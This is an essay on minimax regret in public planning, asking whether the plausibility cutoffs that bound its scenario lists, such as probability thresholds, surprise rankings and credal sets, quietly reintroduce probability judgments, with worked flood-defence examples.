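# Plausibility cutoffs in minimax regret analysis, and whether they bring probability judgments back

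## Minimax regret and why its scenario set has to be bounded

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between courses of action when the outcome depends on an unpredictable future. For each future on a list, the analyst calculates how far each course of action would fall short of the best one for that future. The analyst then picks the course whose largest shortfall is smallest. Public-sector planners like the rule partly because it needs no probabilities. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, cite proposals to use it for siting facilities, managing waste, building flood defences and setting climate policy. British electricity planners call it least-worst regret.

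The option that minimax regret selects depends on which scenarios are included. Analysts usually begin by discarding the scenarios they consider implausible, and this choice can affect the result more than all the calculation that follows.

### Scenarios, options and regret

A scenario is one described way the future could turn out, which the decision-maker does not control. An option is one of the courses of action under comparison. Every pairing of an option with a scenario has a cost, in money or in some other measure of harm. Write C_i(x) for the cost of option x if scenario i comes about. The regret of option x in scenario i is then

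R_i(x) = C_i(x) − the lowest cost available in scenario i.

Regret is never negative, and it is zero for the best option in each scenario. Under the minimax regret rule, the analyst finds each option's largest regret across all the scenarios and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a coastal town has to choose between a light, a medium and a heavy flood defence. An analyst considers three scenarios for the coming decades: mild flooding (A), serious flooding (B) and extreme flooding (C). The illustrative costs below are in millions of pounds and include both the price of the defence and the damage from floods that get past it.

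| Cost | A (mild) | B (serious) | C (extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 40 | 300 |
| Medium | 10 | 15 | 200 |
| Heavy | 50 | 50 | 60 |

The lowest costs are 0 in A, 15 in B and 60 in C. Subtracting them column by column gives the regrets.

| Regret | A | B | C | Largest, with C | Largest, without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 25 | 240 | 240 | 25 |
| Medium | 10 | 0 | 140 | 140 | 10 |
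| Heavy | 50 | 35 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

With all three scenarios included, minimax regret selects Heavy. Its largest regret is 50, in the mild future, where the town has paid for a wall it hardly needed. If the analyst removes C, the largest regrets become 25, 10 and 50, so Medium is selected and Heavy drops from first place to last. The costs are the same, and the ranking changes only because the analyst decided extreme flooding was not worth considering.

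If only Medium's cost in C, the extreme flood, varies, Heavy beats Medium whenever that cost exceeds 110, because Medium's regret then exceeds 50. A cost of 111 therefore leads to the same choice as a cost of 2,000. The likelihood of C has no effect on the choice. The town's engineers might give extreme flooding one chance in ten or one in a million, and the rule would still select the heavy wall as long as C stays on the list.

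### Where the rule came from

The American statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in this form in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had recast statistics as a theory of decisions. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes the review in detail. Savage presented the rule as a way to choose when one cannot attach probabilities to the possible states of the world. He claimed little originality for the idea, since he thought Wald had more than foreshadowed it. He called the shortfall "loss" rather than "regret". In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), he explained that "regret" was too charged with emotion and likely to suggest that people always learn afterwards how much they lost by their mistake.

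Wald's own version minimised the largest cost instead of the largest regret, and Savage thought it untenable. Savage's example is a man whose ladder may be defective. A new ladder costs him 1 unit whatever the state of the old one. Using the old ladder costs him 10 in injuries if it is defective and gains him 1 if it is sound. To keep his largest cost down to 1, he must throw the old ladder away, however many tests suggest it is sound, because no test rules out a cost of 10.

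Tests have some value under minimax regret. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2 (the unit he spends plus the unit he fails to gain), and climbing a defective one has a regret of 9. He should still buy a new ladder if he has no test, but if he has a reliable one, he does better to follow its result, because his expected regret is then small whether or not the ladder is sound.

Infrastructure planners have a similar reason to prefer regret. Anderson and Zachary consider a planner deciding how much electricity generation to build without knowing whether British homes will switch to hydrogen heating. If homes switch, hydrogen infrastructure will cost a lot, however much generation the planner builds. Under a rule based on total cost, that scenario could determine the choice even if the options hardly differed within it, whereas regret subtracts the common cost. Anderson and Zachary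 also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimax regret gave an average cost of about 0.329, against 0.343 for minimax cost, a modest gain on problems much simpler than any real plan.

### Deciding without probabilities

The obvious alternative is to weight each scenario by its probability and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Minimising expected regret selects the same option, because the amount subtracted from the cost in each scenario is the same for every option. For a flood next year, the planner might estimate the probabilities from a long record of tides. No such record exists for domestic heating in 2040, which depends on government policy, technology and public attitudes. The planner would have to use subjective probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that express how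 strongly a person expects something. Savage called them personal probabilities and held that a person's choices reveal them if the choices are consistent.

Many planners distrust such numbers, and the literature on deep uncertainty developed around that distrust. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which analysts can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood or agree on probabilities. This wording follows Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's 2013 encyclopedia entry, *Deep uncertainty*, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote in *Tough enough?* (2022). The entry includes situations in which experts simply cannot agree on the probabilities, as well as a worse case in which people know only that they do not know. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* extends the term to disputes over how the system works and which outcomes are desirable.

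Savage's early defence of the rule also centred on disagreement. According to Giocoli, Savage argued in 1951 that a single person never needs minimax regret, because a single person always has some opinion about what is likely. A group that must act together may have no shared opinion, and no good reason to favour one member's probabilities over another's. Minimax regret then offers a compromise in which no member has to accept what they would regard as a very large loss. By 1961, however, Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure.

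Public bodies have a further reason to use minimax regret. Their decisions can determine whether individual firms succeed or fail, so they want a clear-cut procedure that nobody can suspect of favouritism. Anderson and Zachary count this among the rule's main attractions. If an official assigns a probability of 0.3 to a hydrogen future, every hydrogen company can ask why the figure was not 0.4. Applying minimax regret to a published set of scenarios seems to avoid assigning any probabilities. The rule's caution also appeals to planners, since it focuses on the worst mistake rather than average performance.

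Regret-based planning remains in use. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025), for instance, judges rival uses of biomass partly by their regret. But the method's apparent impartiality has drawn criticism. *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for the British energy regulator Ofgem, lists concerns about least-worst regret among its subjects. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, a note for Britain's electricity system operator, go further and call the rule's objectivity "illusory" because the preferred option depends so heavily on the choice of scenarios.

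### Why the list cannot stay open

In the flood table, a single scenario reversed the verdict. The rule does not limit how many such scenarios people may propose or how strange they may be.

Adding a catastrophe to the scenario set can change the answer only if some options do much worse in it than others. If an asteroid destroys the town whatever it has built, all three options suffer the same damage, so the regrets in that scenario reflect only the price of the defences, and Heavy still wins. But scenarios that do change the answer are easy to invent. An opponent of the heavy wall might describe a future D in which the wall traps river water behind it and floods the town from the landward side, so that Light costs 20, Medium 30 and Heavy 500. Heavy's largest regret rises to 480, and Medium, whose largest regret is 140, wins. A supporter of the heavy wall can then make Heavy win again by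 adding a future E, a storm surge so violent that each of the other two defences costs 600 more than Heavy.

Neither side has to show that its scenario is likely. Whoever describes the future with the widest gap between the options has the most influence on the result, and the next contributor can always describe a wider gap. If the list includes everything anyone can imagine, the largest regret of every option may be unbounded, and then the rule can't identify a best option.

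Adding many moderate scenarios does little to reduce the influence of the extreme ones. Anderson and Zachary consider decisions that set quantities, such as the height of a wall or the capacity of a cable. They prove that with n quantities to set, and under fairly mild conditions on the shape of the regrets, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, and the planner could delete the rest without changing it. For a single quantity, two scenarios are enough, even if the planner has studied hundreds. They conclude that minimax regret often replaces arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. This seems to describe the danger correctly, but it leaves open whether a planner could have better grounds for choosing the few scenarios than for choosing the probabilities.

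Savage had seen that minimax regret can conflict with ordinary judgment. In the early 1950s, almost anyone offered even money would have bet against petrol engines in American cars becoming obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret treats the two outcomes alike and recommends tossing a coin. He also described a maker of paper napkins who does not know how the public will react to different levels of quality. If the manufacturer counts the possible reactions among the states of the world, Savage wrote, the rule applied rigorously would take him out of the napkin business. Savage did not spell out the steps, but presumably he had in mind that the public might refuse the napkins at any quality, a possibility the rule does not let the manufacturer ignore.

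### The plausibility cutoff

The usual remedy is a plausibility cutoff, which is any rule or judgment that decides which scenarios, or which probability distributions, enter the analysis. The town in the example would include floods its engineers consider credible and exclude the stranger proposals from both camps. Dent and colleagues treat such a cutoff as a minimum condition for using minimax regret. They write that each scenario must be reasonably plausible on its own, and that together the scenarios must represent the range of possible futures.

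Savage included a similar condition in his defence of the rule. He found the rule acceptable, roughly, when the largest regret it allows is small compared with the regret that some serious rival would bring in a state of the world that is not "nearly incredible". In the flood table, Heavy risks a regret of 50 and Medium risks 140, but only in C. By Savage's standard, the case for the heavy wall therefore depends on whether extreme flooding is nearly incredible, and the table contains no information about that.

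Computer-based studies often apply the cutoff early, in a fairly technical step. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 analysis by Robalino and Lempert of whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for new energy technology. Before computing any regrets, Robalino and Lempert used data and theory to confine each uncertain input to a plausible range. For example, they allowed the response of economic growth to energy costs to vary only between 0 and 0.1. A search program then selected 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the full range of possibilities. The regrets were computed by simulation, but the analysts' judgment about the ranges determined which futures the simulation could include.

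Cutoffs take three main forms. An analyst can choose a credal set, which is the set of probability distributions they consider admissible, and guard against the worst distribution in it. An analyst can also start from a reference model, a single best-guess distribution, and admit every alternative within a fixed relative entropy of it. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another. In the third form, expert screening, a panel selects the scenarios it judges credible.

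The first two forms use probability distributions openly, and the third appears to do without them. Yet when a panel keeps serious flooding and drops the asteroid, the only apparent reason is that the asteroid is much less likely. The definition of deep uncertainty has a similar problem, since it describes people who cannot rank futures by likelihood but can somehow tell which ones are plausible. Planners adopted minimax regret to avoid supplying probabilities. Can they decide which scenarios to include without supplying them?

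## What it can mean to call a scenario plausible

Whether a plausibility cutoff brings probability judgments back depends on what "plausible" means, and planners seldom define it. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, observes that the concept is used throughout scenario planning, though earlier research had not explored its foundations. At least five definitions are in use, and only one of them mentions probability. A plausible scenario may be one that is consistent with existing knowledge, is a serious possibility given what an inquirer already accepts, has a probability above some threshold, is not too surprising, or makes a coherent and convincing story.

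### Consistency with existing knowledge

On the least demanding reading, a scenario is plausible if nothing in the relevant background knowledge contradicts it, so an analyst must find a contradiction to exclude it. In the flood example, the analyst can exclude future D, in which the heavy wall traps river water, if the town has no river. The analyst can exclude future E, the violent storm surge, if oceanographers can show that the shape of the seabed keeps any surge below the height E requires. Such an argument may use many measurements, but it doesn't measure how likely the scenario is.

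With climate forecasts in mind, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2010) asks in *What's the worst case?* how scientists can justify a claim that something is possible, and in particular a claim about the worst case. If they count a future as possible only once they have shown that it fits what they know, their forecast could leave out an ice sheet collapse caused by a mechanism that nobody had managed to model. If they count every future as possible until someone shows that it conflicts with existing knowledge, the list fills up with speculation that nobody has tried to refute. Betz therefore distinguishes the futures that scientists have shown to be possible from those they have merely failed to rule out.

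That is more informative than a single list, but it doesn't settle which futures enter a minimax regret table. The worst cases tend to be among the futures that nobody has established or refuted, so the planner's decision about that group may determine the result. Computer models may not help much with sorting the futures. Betz (2009) suggested that in some disciplines simulations contribute most to the creative side of scenario work, rather than to its strict and formal methods.

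Requiring a scenario to be consistent with what is known also rules out very few scenarios. An asteroid striking the town and a fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row both pass this test. People who call such futures implausible must be using a stricter standard than consistency.

### Serious possibility

The American philosopher Isaac Levi offered a stronger notion in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). At any moment, an inquirer takes a body of claims for granted in further inquiry and in action. A scenario is a serious possibility if it is consistent with those claims. They can include ordinary claims that might later turn out false, such as the claim that the railway embankment behind the town will still be standing in 2060. As long as the engineers accept that claim, they leave futures without the embankment off the list, and they need a good reason to reopen the question.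 Serious possibility has no degrees. Levi assigned probabilities only to the scenarios that remained, so a planner could apparently rule out scenarios this way without ever assigning probabilities.

The test of serious possibility uses no probabilities itself, but the body of knowledge it relies on may depend on them. Some claims enter that body through observation or trusted testimony. For others, Levi's inquirer weighs the information a new claim would add against the risk of accepting something false, and that risk is a probability. In the simplest version of his rule, from *Gambling with Truth* (1967), an inquirer with n rival hypotheses rejects any whose probability is below q/n, where q, between 0 and 1, expresses how bold the inquirer is. An engineer who takes for granted that no asteroid will hit the town has presumably done some informal version of this weighing.

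### A probability threshold

The most direct cutoff excludes every scenario whose probability falls below a stated figure. The analyst can use any evidence about likelihood to exclude a scenario, including historical records, models and expert estimates. The analyst needs a number for the threshold and must at least judge which side of it each scenario falls on. Risk managers use the term *de minimis* for a risk small enough to ignore. Smith (2022) points out in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that someone driving to the local shops for a missing ingredient does not normally consider the chance of causing a fatal accident on the way.

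Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) repeat the philosopher Martin Peterson's question of why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not a risk larger by a thousandth of one per cent. Peterson concluded that the boundary is vague, but a vague boundary can still separate the clear cases.

A worse problem is that a probability threshold can exclude every scenario if the analyst describes the future in enough detail. Suppose the town's engineers write 1,000 detailed scenarios that cover every possibility and are equally likely, each with a probability of 0.1%. A 1% threshold excludes all of them, although one of them is going to happen.

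If some scenarios are described in more detail than others, the threshold can change the decision even when some scenarios still pass. Suppose mild, serious and extreme flooding have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. All three pass, and minimax regret selects the heavy wall. The analyst then divides only extreme flooding into 100 equally likely versions, according to the month of the flood and where the water comes over. Each version has a probability of 0.1% and falls below the threshold. Only mild and serious flooding remain, so the rule selects the medium defence, even though the total probability of extreme flooding is still 10%.

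In Smith's example, one house in 10,000 in a district has asbestos in its walls, and half of those houses have the blue kind and half the brown. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, someone about to drill into a wall may ignore the chance of blue asbestos and the chance of brown, which are each 1 in 20,000, but not the chance of asbestos of either kind (1 in 10,000).

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes ignoring improbable states as "inescapably partition-sensitive", meaning that people will act differently depending on how they divide up the world. Barrington adds that agents who exclude a state stop distinguishing a small risk from a much smaller one. When such a cutoff is combined with minimax regret, likelihood only determines whether a scenario is included. With a 1% cutoff, for example, a scenario with a probability of 1.1% counts as much as a near certainty,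 while one at 0.9% is ignored.

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a related objection by dividing up the people at risk instead of the scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that a chemical has one chance in 1,000 of killing someone in any given district, independently of the others, and every district council ignores that risk as too small. If 5,000 districts do this, the chance of at least one death is above 99%. Applying the threshold to the whole population would seem to solve the problem, but Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that a regulator would then have to add up the risk over the long run and allow for decisions others have yet to make, such as introducing other chemicals. No real regulator can do that, and the threshold was supposed to make the work easier. They conclude that ignoring small risks has no place in rational decision-making.

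They also describe two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a tiny cancer risk for children with a rare condition. A principle that lets the analyst completely ignore this risk ranks the paints as equally good, even though the safer one is plainly better. This objection seems easier to meet, because a planner could use the excluded scenarios to break ties.

### Replies to the problem of division

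The defender of a threshold could prescribe a level of detail. Smith shows that prescribing the finest available description makes matters worse, though it seems the natural choice because it contains the most information. Drilling into a wall releases dust, and a chemist could distinguish millions of possible mixtures, each with a probability below the threshold. The threshold then excludes every outcome, leaving none to use in the calculation.

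Another possibility is to merge scenarios that have the same costs, because the month of a flood is irrelevant if the damage is the same. This would repair the flood example above, but in practice small details usually change costs slightly. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an essay on whether very small chances should guide long-term priorities, illustrates this difficulty with a pandemic that ends humanity between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055. The chance is tiny for that hour and for every other hour, although the total over a century may be substantial. Grouping the hours by how good or bad the outcome is may fail, because every second that passes could add a little value to the world.

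A relative threshold compares scenarios with each other. In one version, which Smith attributes to the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, an agent ignores an outcome only if its probability is a small fraction of another outcome's. Levi's q/n rule has a similar effect. Neither rule can exclude every scenario, and if 1,000 scenarios are equally likely, both keep them all. But Smith warns that dividing outcomes finely may stop a relative threshold from excluding any. Someone who wanted to keep a remote catastrophe in the analysis could divide the ordinary futures until each was just as improbable.

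The essay on tiny probabilities prefers tail discounting, in which the agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to a fixed total probability. Adapted to minimax regret, this would mean dropping each option's highest regrets while keeping the total probability of the dropped scenarios below 1%. With 1,000 equally likely scenarios, the nine worst for each option would be dropped, and dividing the scenarios further would hardly change the result. This solves the problem of division, but it requires a probability for every scenario in the upper tail, which is the information planners hoped to do without. Ignoring small probabilities also raises other problems. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) compares several ways of doing it and finds that cases where a series of choices leads such an agent to a sure loss are a difficult challenge.

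Some risk analysts accept that the de minimis principle has theoretical problems but defend its use in practice. Aven and Seif, for example, call it a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", a defence that Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answer in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. The principle may well be useful to a regulator with a settled list of hazards that nobody has an interest in redrawing. But in a dispute over a sea wall, the people drawing up the list may know which way of dividing the hazards favours their side.

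### Degrees of surprise

Smith's own reply is to base the cutoff on a ranking of outcomes by how abnormal they would be, instead of on probability. An outcome is abnormal in this sense if it would need a special explanation. If a bus journey that normally takes twenty minutes takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or a diversion. If an opponent at poker holds a better hand, no special explanation is needed, however unlikely the hand was.

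Economists and philosophers had built similar scales before. In the 1940s, the economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed that people facing an unrepeatable decision ask how much each outcome would surprise them, given what they know now. His measure, potential surprise, runs from zero for outcomes they see no obstacle to, up to a maximum for outcomes they consider impossible. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, argues that Shackle's theory suits scenario planning because it relies on plausibility instead of probability and attends to extreme outcomes. The theory also works when the list of scenarios is incomplete. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a planner who thinks of a new scenario has to take probability away from something else, but several rival scenarios can all have zero surprise, and adding another doesn't change their scores.

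The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn later gave such scales an exact form, the ranking function, and Smith's measure of abnormality satisfies the same axioms. A ranking function assigns every proposition a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity if the proposition is impossible. A proposition that must be true has rank 0. The rank of "X or Y" is the lower of the ranks of X and Y, because "X or Y" can come true through whichever is less surprising.

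That last axiom replaces the addition rule of probability. Suppose a sea wall could fail in three ways, no two of which can happen together.

| Event | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A ship strikes the wall | 4% | 2 |
| The foundations wash out | 3% | 2 |
| The concrete proves faulty | 2% | 3 |
| One of the three happens | 9% | 2 |

The probabilities add up to 9%, while the combined rank is just the lowest of the three.

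Under this rule, an analyst who finds the 1,000 scenarios equally surprising excludes none of them. One of them must happen, so "one of the 1,000 happens" has rank 0. That rank is the lowest of the scenarios' ranks, and since their ranks are all equal, each scenario has rank 0. The same holds for a million scenarios. More generally, if a scenario that passes the cutoff is divided into more detailed ones, at least one of those also passes. Smith concedes that further detail can still matter, because an analyst may split a scenario into an ordinary version and a bizarre one and then ignore the bizarre one. But he proves that beyond a certain level of detail, further division has no effect.

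On this reading, excluding a scenario requires evidence that something would have to go badly wrong for it to happen. Whether the analyst also needs numbers depends on the version. Shackle's scale can be purely ordinal, because a set of alternatives is as surprising as its least surprising member, and finding that member requires only an ordering. Spohn's ranks have to be numbers, though not probabilities, because the rank of "X and Y" is the rank of X plus the extra rank that Y adds once X has happened.

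A drawback of ranks is that small risks never accumulate. Smith describes a damaged building whose roof rests on twenty supports and collapses if any one of them fails. If each support independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 33%. But if each failure has rank 3, the collapse also has rank 3, so a cutoff that lets the residents ignore each failure also lets them ignore the collapse. Smith leaves this problem unsolved, and he notes that a probability threshold doesn't solve it either, since someone could divide the collapse into versions improbable enough to fall below the threshold.

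Ranks behave roughly like orders of magnitude of probability. If rank 1 means about one chance in a hundred and rank 2 means one in ten thousand, the most likely item accounts for most of the total probability in a short list, so taking the lowest rank is a fair approximation to adding the probabilities. The approximation fails with twenty items of rank 1, because together they come to about one chance in five. Infrastructure tends to resemble the twenty-item case, since it has many components that each seem safe.

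Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, object that abnormal things can be common. Most diseases are departures from normal bodily function, and some are frequent, deadly and cheap to treat. This objection applies only to abnormality cutoffs. Lundgren and Stefánsson also mention radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from the ground. Even where radon is usual, extreme concentrations are abnormal, so an abnormality cutoff may remove the most dangerous cases first. A probability threshold does much the same whenever the worst levels are also the rarest, so the radon example seems to count against both kinds of cutoff. Smith could have the cutoff exclude less in particular cases, but Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that the principle would then let analysts exclude more or less whatever they already thought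 they should.

### A coherent, convincing story

Scenario planners often use a less formal standard. They treat a scenario as a narrative, which is plausible if its parts fit together and its audience can take it seriously. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. They require enough evidence that the scenario could occur, in addition to coherence. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, question how sharply the field should separate plausibility from probability, and suggest that some of its established distinctions have been unproductive.

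On this reading, a scenario is excluded when a reader finds a gap in the plot or an actor behaving without a motive. Different audiences can therefore judge the same scenario differently. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) examines a national project on the future of nanotechnology and treats plausibility as something the participants had to negotiate.

The story itself needs no number, though some projects add one. ARCUS, an American consortium for Arctic research, describes an exercise in which each key factor, such as a driver of change, has two to five possible developments. The method scores how plausibly each development will occur relative to the others for that factor, and how consistent it is with developments in other factors. A score for how plausibly something will occur, relative to a full list of alternatives, is hard to tell apart from a probability.

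The main trouble with stories is that adding detail makes them more convincing but less probable. If a story has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of about 33%. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people tend to judge a more detailed story to be more probable. Their subjects included 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, who were mostly professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many of whom had used scenarios in their work.

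Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. They asked the other group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because it adds a condition to the first. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. In a second pair of questions, the average was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Both differences were statistically significant.

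In a similar test with 245 students at the University of British Columbia, half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Their average estimate was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the cause serves as an anchor. People find it easier to judge how likely a flood is after an earthquake than how likely the two are together, and the first probability, which is higher, pulls up their estimate of the second. In the forecasters' defense, each group saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The mention of Poland may have reminded its readers of a route to a diplomatic break that the group with the shorter question overlooked. The mistake would then be that group's failure of imagination.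 The practical result for a scenario panel is much the same, since the panel takes a future with a vivid cause more seriously than the broader future that contains it.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main tool for estimating probability. *Burdensome Details*, an online essay on the same experiment, warns that futurists may produce detailed future histories that sound far more credible than they should. It adds that learning to avoid the error in a direct comparison does not cure the general habit. Overrating a detailed story may do little harm in a planning workshop, where the story only has to start a discussion. But under minimax regret a single scenario can decide the answer, so a good storyteller on the panel may have more influence than anyone intended.

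The other four readings rule this error out by definition. If a detailed scenario is consistent with existing knowledge, or is a serious possibility, so is the broader scenario that contains it. More detail can never raise a probability or lower a rank. People who apply these tests intuitively may still make the error, and ordinary surprise is a poor guide. Tversky and Kahneman note that hearing that a tennis champion lost the first set is more surprising than hearing that she lost the first set and won the match. On Spohn's scale, the longer report must be at least as surprising as the shorter one. A panel that uses such a scale therefore has to check its reactions against the axioms, much as a panel estimating probabilities would.

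### Which readings avoid probability

Of the five readings, only the probability threshold is explicitly stated in terms of probability. The other four can exclude a scenario without anyone stating how likely it is, but each has its own drawback. A planner who requires only strict consistency has to keep the asteroid and almost every other catastrophe an opponent can invent. Serious possibility excludes the asteroid, provided the planner can explain why it is safe to take its absence for granted. An ordering by surprise handles finely divided scenarios well but misses dangers that build up from many small sources. Stories are the easiest to use in a meeting, but they can become more appealing as they become less probable.

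For the flood-defence table, a ranking of surprise looks the most useful of the four, if the engineers separately examine risks that accumulate. It can exclude far-fetched futures, and it does not depend on how finely someone describes the ordinary ones. The planner still has to choose a cutoff rank, and an engineer who calls extreme flooding too surprising to include may just mean that it is too unlikely.

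## Cutoffs on probability distributions: credal sets and reliability thresholds

A planner who drops extreme flooding from the list because it seems too unlikely is making a yes-or-no decision about likelihood, which comes in degrees. The planner could instead keep all three scenarios and restrict their probabilities, applying the cutoff to probability distributions. A distribution gives every scenario a probability, and its probabilities add up to 100%. One distribution might give mild, serious and extreme flooding 70%, 25% and 5%, while another gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. The planner decides which distributions to admit and looks for a defence that does tolerably well under all of them.

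### Credal sets and minimax expected regret

The admitted distributions form what Isaac Levi called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee, in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs. One of the entry's examples is the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. With a credal set, a person can answer "between 0.6 and 0.9" without having to defend an exact figure.

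Small differences in a probability can change a decision. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) imagine a delivery robot that falls down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken one cake if the stairs are low and ten if they are high, and the customer will accept one broken cake but not ten. Given the example's payoffs, the robot should open the box and count if the two heights are equally likely. If the high stairs have a probability of 51%, it should go back for new cakes, and if the low stairs have 51%, it should continue the delivery. Halpern and Leung ask what could make any of these probabilities the right one. Under minimax regret, the robot counts, because counting has a maximum regret of 4,999, compared with 10,000 for each of the other two actions.

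Minimax expected regret extends that rule to credal sets. For one distribution p, the analyst multiplies an option's regret in each scenario by the scenario's probability and adds up the results, which gives the option's expected regret under p. The analyst repeats this for every distribution in the set and notes the largest figure for each option. The rule selects the option whose largest figure is smallest. If P is the credal set, it chooses x to minimise

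max over p in P of Σ p_i R_i(x).

Halpern and Leung point out that ordinary minimax regret and expected cost are the two extremes of this rule. If the set contains every possible distribution, an option's worst expected regret is its largest regret, so the rule gives the same answer as minimax regret. This is because an expected regret is a weighted average of the option's regrets, which can't exceed the largest of them and equals it when the distribution puts all its probability on the scenario where that regret occurs. If the set contains a single distribution, the analyst minimises expected regret, which selects the same option as minimising expected cost.

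Deleting a scenario also fits this scheme. Removing extreme flooding from the flood table has the same result as admitting every distribution that gives extreme flooding a probability of zero. Few engineers would defend that figure, and a credal set lets them use a higher one.

### A cap on the probability of extreme flooding

Suppose the town's engineers agree only that extreme flooding has a probability of at most k. They admit every distribution within this limit, including one that makes mild flooding certain.

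The medium defence has regrets of 10 in the mild future, 0 in the serious one and 140 in the extreme one. Its worst admissible distribution gives extreme flooding the full k and puts the rest on mild flooding, so its worst expected regret is

10(1 − k) + 140k = 10 + 130k.

The heavy defence has regrets of 50, 35 and 0. Its worst distribution puts all the probability on mild flooding, so its worst expected regret is 50 whatever the cap. The light defence has a worst expected regret of 25 + 215k, which is always higher than the medium defence's 10 + 130k. The choice therefore switches from the medium to the heavy defence when 10 + 130k reaches 50, at k = 4/13, or about 31%.

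| Cap on extreme flooding | Light | Medium | Heavy | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 10 | 50 | Medium |
| 10% | 46.5 | 23 | 50 | Medium |
| 25% | 78.75 | 42.5 | 50 | Medium |
| 50% | 132.5 | 75 | 50 | Heavy |
| 100% | 240 | 140 | 50 | Heavy |

The top row gives the same result as the analysis without extreme flooding, and the bottom row gives the same result as ordinary minimax regret. For the rows in between, the engineers only have to judge whether the probability of extreme flooding could be as high as 31%, without estimating it precisely. An engineer who puts it at one in ten and a colleague who puts it at one in a million can both accept the medium defence.

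With a cap, the size of the losses matters even beyond the point at which ordinary minimax regret switches to Heavy. The choice now switches to Heavy when the cap reaches 40/(r − 10), where r is Medium's regret in an extreme flood. If that flood cost ten times as much behind the light and medium defences, r would be 1,940 and the choice would switch at a cap of about 2%. An opponent can still change the answer by inventing a more destructive flood, but the lower the cap, the more destructive that flood has to be.

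A cap also avoids the problem of division if it applies to the whole event. If an analyst splits extreme flooding into 100 versions, their combined probability still cannot exceed k, so the calculation doesn't change. Separate caps on each version bring the problem back. A cap of 1% on each of 100 versions would allow extreme flooding to be certain. A cap of 0.05% on each of 1,000 scenarios that cover every possibility would leave no admissible distribution, because the probabilities could add up to at most 50% rather than 100%.

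Minimax expected regret assesses each option against the probability distribution that is worst for that option, so using it isn't the same as assuming the worst about extreme flooding. A planner who was sure of a 25% chance of extreme flooding and a 75% chance of mild flooding would build the heavy wall, whose expected regret is 37.5, compared with 42.5 for the medium defence. A planner who assumes only that the chance of extreme flooding is at most 25% would build the medium defence, because the heavy wall's expected regret is highest when there is no chance of extreme flooding.

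Heavy's worst expected regret comes from a distribution that makes mild flooding certain, which is hard to believe. If the engineers also cap the probability of mild flooding at 70%, that regret falls to 45.5 and the switch comes at 27.5%. Other possible limits are on the ratio between two scenarios' probabilities or on a distribution's relative entropy from a best guess. Each limit brings in more of what the engineers believe, and they need some way to decide which limits their evidence supports.

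### Reliability thresholds

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed that decision-makers grade probability distributions by how well evidence supports them and discard those with the least support. They started from a pattern of choice that Daniel Ellsberg had described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 green ones. A second contains 100 red and green balls in unknown proportion. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on green. No single probability for red in the second urn explains both preferences, because red and green would each have to be less likely than one half. Gärdenfors and Sahlin held that people avoid the second urn because any probability they assign to a draw from it is unreliable.

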